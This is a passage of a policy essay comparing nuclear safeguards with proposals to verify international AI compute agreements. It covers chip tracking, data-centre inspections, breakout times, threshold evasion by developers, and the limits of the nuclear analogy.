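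Other sensors would be more useful for checking a suspicious site than for searching a country. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them. Instruments that detect vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, like the magnetometers Habib studied for detecting centrifuge plants. Intercepted communications may reveal little, because the most distinctive data traffic during AI training stays inside the facility. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues expect satellite and aerial images to help most when inspectors can visit the sites the images identify.

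Combining detection methods can improve the chance of finding a hidden site if the methods fail for different reasons. If satellite images and electricity records each revealed half of all hidden sites, and their failures were independent, together they would reveal three-quarters. But shrinking a facility makes both methods less effective. If each found only 10 percent of very small sites, the two together would find 19 percent.

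## Proposals to track chips and inspect data centres

Because small data centres are hard to find, several proposals would track AI chips from the factory onward. Tracking chips is the counterpart of export controls on centrifuge parts, while other measures adapt the inspections at enrichment plants. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling advanced AI through its hardware and sorted their measures into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, and six would let inspectors demand access to suspicious sites.

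### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the most advanced AI chips from the factories that make them, of which they count fewer than 20. Each chip would have a unique number. Its makers and owners would record every transfer, from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would compare the factories' output with the records and then check a random sample of chips at their stated locations.

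As with uranium cylinders, random checks detect large diversions more easily than small ones. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chips chosen at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has moved only 100, the chance falls to 26 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips to restore the 95 percent chance. A treaty with a low threshold would therefore need far more checking.

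Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could use another device to send replies that appear to come from the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined government. They think this method needs two to four years of development, whereas a register and physical counts could start within a year.

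The US Blue Lantern programme for arms exports is a partial precedent for tracking chips. US officials check buyers before licensing a sale, before shipment and after delivery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar programme for AI hardware. Blue Lantern is evidence that a government can check selected exports after they leave the country, but tracking millions of chips would be a much larger job.

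### Chips already in use

Tracking new production would leave a gap unless inspectors also had a reliable count of existing chips, just as they needed a count of Iran's centrifuges in 2016. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data to estimate the size of this gap. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and about 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

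The ceiling is not firm. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that the researchers estimated total sales and divided them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. They did not track individual chips. Epoch AI also has no definitive breakdown of the "other" owners, so the step from 4.5 million chips to one million is a judgement. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers ownership, not use, so a company in the data could still keep some chips at a secret site, especially if its government wanted it to.

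If a million chips each matched an H100, together they would draw about 1,000 MW, as much as the largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue. Newer chips can each do more than twice as much computing. Hiding a million chips in one place would be very difficult. If they were spread over 100 sites, each site would hold 10,000, which is around the smallest size that satellite searches have reliably detected.

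### Declarations and inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) proposes a system that starts with declarations, as the IAEA's does. Organisations that own or use thousands of advanced chips would report where the chips are and what they have been used for. Inspectors would then try to confirm that the chips did the reported work, that the work followed the rules, that the same data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no other large cluster exists.

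Counting chips is the part closest to nuclear practice. Inspectors would check the building against its declared design, match chips to the register and install cameras that reveal tampering. Scher and Thiergart also propose monitoring the gates through which equipment enters and leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at a few missile factories, but the later New START treaty left it out, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, according to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. Inspectors at a data centre's gates would also have to detect objects much smaller than missiles.

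Checking what the chips compute is harder. One method is to repeat random parts of a declared training run on trusted computers and compare the results. Another is to measure the chips' power use and check whether the declared tasks account for all of it. A developer might fake the records used in the first method, and the second is imprecise. Both sides would also have to trust the computers and sensors. Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions but say the technical methods need substantial research before governments could rely on them.

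Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder rule that needs no access to a developer's code. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still generate text for users, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, much as they check the pipes in a centrifuge hall. The rule would obstruct some permitted uses, such as generating video, and it could fail if developers found ways to train models with less communication.

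To visit undeclared sites, inspectors would need the right to make challenge inspections, which are prompted by a specific suspicion. A treaty would have to settle who can order one. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to agree, according to Baker's 2023 study. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusing an inspection as a violation in itself. This would give other governments grounds to respond, but inspectors would still lack access to the site, as they do in Iran.

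Baker and colleagues consider challenge inspections only a supplement to other methods, because inspectors first need a lead and a developer could spread its work over many small sites. They give more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies, which fits the record of secret enrichment plants. Large AI projects have many potential informants. The published credits for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of potential informants could shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

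Inspections need not be too expensive if the rules cover only very large training runs. In 2023 Baker roughly estimated that inspections under such rules would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. The estimate would not hold if the threshold were low enough to include thousands of small data centres.

### Breakout time for a watched data centre

A government could also openly or secretly turn a declared data centre to a forbidden training run. The time it would need is the counterpart of breakout time at an enrichment plant:

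time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

The table assumes that each H100-equivalent can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision used for training, that the run achieves 40 percent of this speed, and that the whole site switches to the forbidden run at once. The columns use limits from the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another proposal would set the limit at 10²⁵, and two others at 10²⁷.

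| Size of data centre | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The shortest times are unrealistic, because splitting a small run among so many chips would waste much of their capacity. If the site achieved 20 percent of full speed instead of 40, every time in the table would double. But the differences between the columns are much larger than these errors. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, monthly visits could give useful warning if the limit were 10²⁷ operations. If the limit were 10²⁵, a run could finish within three days, so inspectors would need instruments that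 work continuously, as they would at a large commercial centrifuge plant.

Earlier training shortens the time needed to exceed a computing limit, as earlier enrichment shortens the time needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a developer has legally trained a model with 90 percent of that amount, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit in about three days, instead of 29 days from scratch. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this with a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. The same site could reach that limit in about seven hours.

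Better algorithms also shorten training time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in two years a model that now takes 29 days to train would take about three days on the same chips. A limit that stayed at 10²⁵ operations would then allow models it was meant to prevent, and lowering the limit would reduce the warning time.

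Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times longer. For the 29-day run on 10,000 H100-equivalents, a violator would have to have fewer than 100 available to use unnoticed. Inspectors would therefore need to account for computing work very accurately. If they could account for only 95 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the other 5 percent, equal to the capacity of 5,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the same run in 58 days.

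### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable before monitoring known chips or tracking new ones does. Inspectors monitor known chips individually, so the method still works at a lower threshold, though it requires more work. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the authorities can cut the building's power. If governments lost track of new chips, they could halt production, since few factories make them. A lower threshold might eventually make small secret chip factories worthwhile, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these to be easier to find than the data centres they would supply. The authorities have no similar last resort for hidden chips, because they cannot switch off a data centre without knowing where it is.

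If governments tracked every new chip, the stock of hidden chips could not grow, so they would need to search for it only once, when the agreement began. But better algorithms would still let the same chips train more capable models each year, so a stock too small to matter at first could become dangerous later.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion by considering how a developer could split up a training run. Instead of using 100,000 chips in one place, a government might use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 MW, whereas satellite searches have worked well for sites above 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend relying mainly on tracking chips, although they think looking for data centres could work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered.

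These arguments are convincing about which task becomes harder fastest, but they are weaker evidence that the other two are manageable even now. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a full system of inspectors, cameras, sensors and chip tracking would be technically sufficient, and they don't analyse legal, commercial and political obstacles. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand a capable government. The analysis also excludes consumer graphics chips. If developers learned to train dangerous models on large numbers of those, a register of specialised AI chips would miss them.

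### How nuclear inspections grew stronger

The nuclear record offers some guidance for building such a system. Baker found in 2023 that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors, expanded during the 1960s to all declared nuclear facilities, and began to address undeclared ones in the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union initially relied on satellites and other national intelligence, then accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles and later of long-range ones.

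Almost every strong system has weaker predecessors, so the sequence alone does not prove that starting small is the best approach. Baker also cites histories of the negotiations, which record that many states would not accept stricter safeguards until they had experience with milder ones. But starting small also left gaps in the early safeguards, which Iraq exploited before governments narrowed them.

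Baker also recommends giving an initial AI inspection system flexible legal powers, so that inspectors can strengthen it when governments become willing. The recommendation draws on the IAEA's experience in the 1990s, when improvements it could adopt by majority vote, such as new inspection technology, spread years faster and more widely than the Additional Protocol, which each state had to ratify.

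Verification measures can stall even when they don't need ratification. Wide-area environmental sampling is apparently still waiting for approval from the IAEA's board. The test-ban treaty is more encouraging. Although the treaty is not in force, its organisation has been building a network of 300 sensors, and the network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

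No international agreement to track AI chips or inspect data centres was in force by late 2026. The rules governments had adopted were national or European. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reviews the main ones.

| Measure | Status in April 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Adopted | An independent technical check on how much computing a developer used |
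| US order requiring reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | No longer applies |
| US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Adopted October 2022, revised October 2023 | A built-in way to check where chips are and who uses them after the sale |
| British government testing of AI models before release | Voluntary | A way to verify compliance if developers stop cooperating |
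| International chip register, data centre inspections and challenge inspections | Proposed | An agreement to create them |

The European threshold and the former American one both relied on figures that developers or cloud companies reported themselves. In nuclear terms, these governments had introduced declarations without inspections to check them. The export controls are closer to nuclear ones because they require licences for listed goods, but they do not track a chip to its final location.

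The revoked American order is also a reason for caution about Baker's advice. Because the president had issued it without a vote in Congress, the next president could revoke it alone about 15 months later. Ansari argues that the order at least showed that governments can administer reporting rules based on computing power. It is still unknown whether the reports would have been accurate if a company had wanted to mislead the government.

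Ansari rated 20 hardware-related measures and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least developed. Cloud companies already keep billing records that could reveal large training runs, and authorities can roughly gauge a site's activity from electricity meters. In tests where operators cooperated, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Reliable meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, which means between late 2031 and 2034 even if chip companies had begun in earnest in April 2026.

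## Where the comparison with AI compute fails

Proposals for chip registers and data centre inspections draw partly on nuclear safeguards, but some differences between AI computing and enrichment make control harder and others make it easier. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare making chips to mining uranium and training a model to enriching it, though they concede in a footnote that the match is inexact. A chip, like a centrifuge, is a machine that processes material, and the material is data.

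A secret enrichment plant needs a hidden supply of uranium as well as machines, and inspectors in Iran could track both under the 2015 deal. The equivalent material for AI is data, which anyone can copy, so AI inspectors would have only the machines to track.

### A fixed amount of work and a moving frontier

Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, whichever type of machine is used. Nextgov quotes Kemp as saying that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while countries' abilities have grown. Because the amount of enrichment needed per bomb is fixed, a government that wanted only a few bombs could use every improvement in enrichment to make its plant smaller.

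The move to centrifuges is too pessimistic a precedent for frontier models, because leading AI developers have instead used their efficiency gains for more computing. According to Ansari, the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. If that continued, it would cancel out a 50-fold gain in hardware efficiency in less than three years, and a frontier training run would then draw as much power as before. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did and need 5 gigawatts. If new hardware cut that power 50-fold, the site would still draw 100 megawatts, and satellite searches have worked well for sites above 10 megawatts.

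A fixed compute threshold is more like the bomb. Sastry and colleagues expect the compute needed to match a particular model to fall each year, while the compute needed to build the best model rises. Which trend matters more depends on the danger. A government that fears falling behind a rival cares mainly about the best models, but a terrorist who wants help designing a pathogen needs only a model that can provide it, even if better ones exist.

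The 2025 AI Frontiers guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even the oldest type of nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, a small hidden data centre is usually less alarming than a small hidden enrichment plant. The commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

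Frontier AI is also easier to control because chips become outdated. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since a company must keep buying new generations to stay competitive. A country cut off from new chips would soon fall behind, whereas centrifuges built to a 1960s design could still supply a bomb. Old chips would still be useful, though, to anyone trying to cross a fixed threshold.

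Enrichment has no counterpart to better algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, algorithms alone would cut the computing needed for a given ability 50-fold in about three and a half years. Replacing diffusion with centrifuges cut the electricity needed for enrichment by the same factor, but the Soviet Union took almost three decades to complete the switch. The enrichment precedent is therefore too optimistic for a fixed level of ability.

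The amount of computing is also a poorer measure of danger than the level of enrichment. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 60 percent can calculate how much work remains before it reaches weapons grade. But Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes better than people could after a training run of under 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. The American reporting order of 2023 dealt with this by making the threshold for models trained on biological sequences a thousand times lower than the general one.

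Developers can also get around a threshold by reusing earlier work. Ansari describes how a company could train a large model above the limit, keep it private and use it to teach a smaller model that stays below. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used to train it. Reusing a model resembles a breakout that starts with enriched uranium, except that developers can reuse the model indefinitely, while a kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb.

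### Traces, copies and rented machines

Chips are not radioactive, and Sastry and colleagues consider this a serious limit on the analogy. Border officials can't detect chips as they might detect uranium, and many nuclear inspections rely on measuring radiation. But the difference is smaller at borders, because new centrifuge parts aren't radioactive either. Authorities found the parts on the *BBC China* through intelligence about Khan's network.

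The difference is larger inside a facility, where computing leaves no residue like the uranium particles that inspectors found at Iran's Kalaye workshop. Inspectors also could not rely on the kind of accounting used for uranium, because a finished model cannot be matched to its training data by balancing inputs against outputs. The nearest equivalent is an account of how the chips' time was used.

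The most important difference is probably that a trained AI model can be copied. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to make. Sastry and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can skip the expensive training run. Using a model takes much less computing than training it. A small undetected enrichment plant might supply one bomb a year, and other governments could still act after the first. But a model from one undetected training run could be copied to any number of users, and nobody could take the copies back.

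This is less alarming if the government that trains the model wants to keep it for itself. Running thousands of copies at once would also still require a lot of chips. But someone might steal the weights. Belfield reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level needed to stop criminal gangs or insiders. Ansari notes that the files for the largest models run to terabytes, so a theft may be easier to notice. Some companies publish their weights anyway. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observed that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download.

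A developer doesn't need to own or import chips. It can rent them in another country and download the finished model. Enrichment companies also serve foreign customers, but their product travels in steel cylinders that inspectors can weigh. Renting creates bills and customer records, which could make a secret project easier to find than one on privately owned chips, but a customer can make it harder to find by dividing the work among several companies. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each.

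Developers can also split a training run between distant sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, had to exchange results only once every 38 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. If they can, several small data centres could replace one large one, with little except data traffic to connect them. By contrast, additional enrichment sites would each need uranium, machines and staff, and would give informants more to report.

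The strongest sceptical argument, according to Ansari, comes from the scholar Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and concludes that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such computing. The argument goes too far for the largest training runs, which still use enormous sites. But Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs.

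### Lawful uses and the missing treaty

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear division between peaceful and harmful uses that AI lacks. A country can run a reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where to draw the line between peaceful and military use, and that governments had to negotiate it. Iran's history supports this, since nothing in physics puts the line at 3.67 percent enrichment, the limit in the 2015 deal. But once negotiators had chosen that number, inspectors could measure whether Iran was keeping to it. No instrument can measure whether people will use a model peacefully, so an AI agreement would have to limit something measurable,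 such as the amount of computing or performance on tests of dangerous abilities.

Because AI has so many lawful uses, broad controls would also be expensive and intrusive. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer chips. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and only about one in 400,000 of all chips. Controlling only these chips would avoid much of the expense and intrusion, but it would be enough only if developers can't train dangerous models on the other 99 percent.

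Most countries have accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material under the NPT, so a secret enrichment plant in one of them would usually be a violation. By contrast, no treaty requires governments to declare their data centres, so a hidden one breaks no international rule, and other governments have no agreed right to visit it.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to fill part of this gap. Just as Article III of the NPT makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, members of the agreement would sell advanced chips in large numbers only to countries that complied with the rules of a new International AI Agency. At first, the agreement would need only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield accepts that other countries might resent it, as many resent the NPT, for allowing only some countries to have a technology.

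Resentment of this kind has defeated a nuclear plan before. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* still describes a non-proliferation treaty with added rules on use as the only multilateral option with a strong precedent, but suggests it might work less well for AI.

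Governments could remove this difference by signing a treaty, but chips, unlike uranium, would still not be radioactive. They would have to act faster than they did on enrichment. The IAEA was founded in 1957, the year the first Soviet centrifuge plant began operating, but its model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material dates from the early 1970s.

### Small plants and easily built machines

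The supply of chips looks easier to control than the supply of centrifuges. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Belfield thinks a chip register could start with reports from six companies.

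Centrifuges escaped control because they were small, which made plants hard to find, and simple to build, which made it hard to stop a country from equipping a plant. Kemp judged that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials, so the number of manufacturers of listed goods may not show how many countries could equip a plant. If every centrifuge had come from one factory, governments could have counted the machines as they left and worried much less about finding the plants.

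Efficient AI hardware would reproduce the whole problem only if many countries could also make it. The table separates the two properties.

| Technology | Size of a facility that matters | Who can make the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Usually large | A few industrial countries at first |
| Gas centrifuges | Small | Most countries, in Kemp's judgement |
| Today's AI chips | Large for frontier models | A few advanced factories |
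| Much more efficient chips of the same kind | Small for a fixed threshold | A few advanced factories |
| New AI hardware that older factories can make | Small for a fixed threshold | Factories in more countries |

Even if production stayed in a few factories, more powerful chips would make tracking harder. Suppose each new chip did the work of 50 H100s. A facility equivalent to 10,000 H100s would then need only 200 of them. If an owner of 100,000 such chips hid 200, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have only about a 45 percent chance of finding one missing. A treaty would need more thorough counting, but inspectors would still know where to start.

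### New hardware and scarce factories

China's progress with conventional chips already shows how a bottleneck can weaken. Export controls have denied Chinese companies extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so they use an older kind of lithography and print the finest patterns in several passes. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, reported that this method is slow and costly, wastes many chips and can't produce chips as good as the best foreign ones. But CNAS thought China could still make enough chips this way to speed up its AI progress.

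The older machines also come from ASML. In 2024, 70 percent of its sales of these machines were to Chinese buyers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The Chinese workaround makes EUV less of a bottleneck but still leaves China heavily dependent on a foreign supplier. By contrast, some of the centrifuge programmes Kemp describes needed no more than 15 technical staff.

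AI Frontiers nevertheless calls the dominance of today's chip suppliers temporary and points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Belfield replies that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that several near-monopolies have survived even though their high profits attracted competitors. Both could be right over different periods. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up the growth of the rival's own industry. Kemp similarly feared that closing the black market would push countries to make their own centrifuges.

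Photonic chips, which process information with light, could be a bigger change. MERICS's *Photonic chip* explains that they have larger features than advanced electronic chips, so factories can make them with older machines that are plentiful in China. In June 2025 a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University announced that it had completed a production line that can make 12,000 six-inch wafers a year. The head of a Beijing company with another photonic chip line said the process needed no EUV machines, according to All About Industries' *Photonics as a potential blockade breaker in China*.

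If each wafer on the Shanghai line yielded ten working AI chips, the line could make 120,000 chips a year. If each chip matched an H100, which is a very generous assumption, a month's output would fill a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents. But it is a research line, and we can't infer from its wafer capacity how useful the chips would be for training AI.

Photonic chips probably won't free developers from electronic ones soon. Sastry and colleagues called optical computing mostly speculative in 2024. CSIS's *Controlling Light* also considers photonic chips unlikely to replace electronic ones soon and expects the two to work together. However, it says photonics could give China at least a partial path to the leading edge without the most advanced equipment. Chinese authorities' priorities include accelerators that combine the two, according to The Next Web (2026). A hybrid machine could still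 depend on scarce electronic parts even if its optical parts were easy to make.

The same question applies to analog chips, which calculate with continuously varying voltages or currents instead of ones and zeros, and to neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells. Sastry and colleagues expected neuromorphic chips to rely on the existing silicon supply chain in the short term and to be useful mainly for running trained models. To judge any such technology, an analyst would need to know how much power it uses, which of its parts are hard to make, and how many factories can make them.

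If older factories could make a complete and competitive AI accelerator, American-led export controls would be much less effective. An agreement that included China might still work, because a factory that makes chips by the thousand would still be a large, specialised site that inspectors could visit. Inspecting factories was not an option for controlling centrifuges, since most countries could make them in ordinary workshops. On present evidence, new AI hardware is more likely to add a few countries to the list of suppliers than to make production possible almost everywhere.

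Consumer chips could also undermine control. Sastry and colleagues see no fundamental reason why developers couldn't train models by linking many gaming chips, although they considered large-scale training of this kind infeasible in 2024. If it became practical, nobody would need to build a secret factory, because the chips would already be in shops and homes. That would be worse for control than the spread of centrifuges, which each country still had to build or buy.

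### Defenders and critics of the analogy

Critics disagree about what should replace the nuclear model. AI Frontiers prefers technical standards and existing regulators, and cites international aviation and telecommunications bodies as examples. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules about behaviour, such as the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, which limited dangerous manoeuvres without requiring either navy to give up ships. They accept that governments can control advanced chips, but their main objection is that this won't stop a trained model from spreading.

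On chips, critics and defenders disagree less than their titles suggest. AI Frontiers says that export controls can give a country an advantage until competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues likewise suggest that controls on computing may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and want society to use the time to prepare. Belfield is more ambitious but names developments that would weaken the case for new institutions, including much better algorithms and distributed training, both of which have since advanced.

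Sastry and colleagues also defend the comparison by pointing out that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons and that terrorists have never used one, which they partly credit to nuclear controls. Those controls were helped by the fact that nuclear material is scarce and cannot be copied, so their success is better evidence for restricting chips than for containing finished models.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It can supply concepts, show which policies would fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that any particular nuclear measure would work for AI. The sample also probably favours the analogy, because Hatz left out works that discussed it without engaging enough with a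 nuclear case, and writers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to study such a case.

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose strategy Hatz describes, borrow from nuclear deterrence as well as from non-proliferation. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on a country's AI infrastructure deters it from seeking dominance through superintelligence. In nuclear deterrence, hidden weapons can make peace more stable, because neither side can destroy them in a surprise attack. Hidden data centres would have the opposite effect, because rivals could not credibly threaten to bomb a site they couldn't find. Cyberattacks might still reach it, but smaller AI facilities would weaken both inspections and this deterrence.
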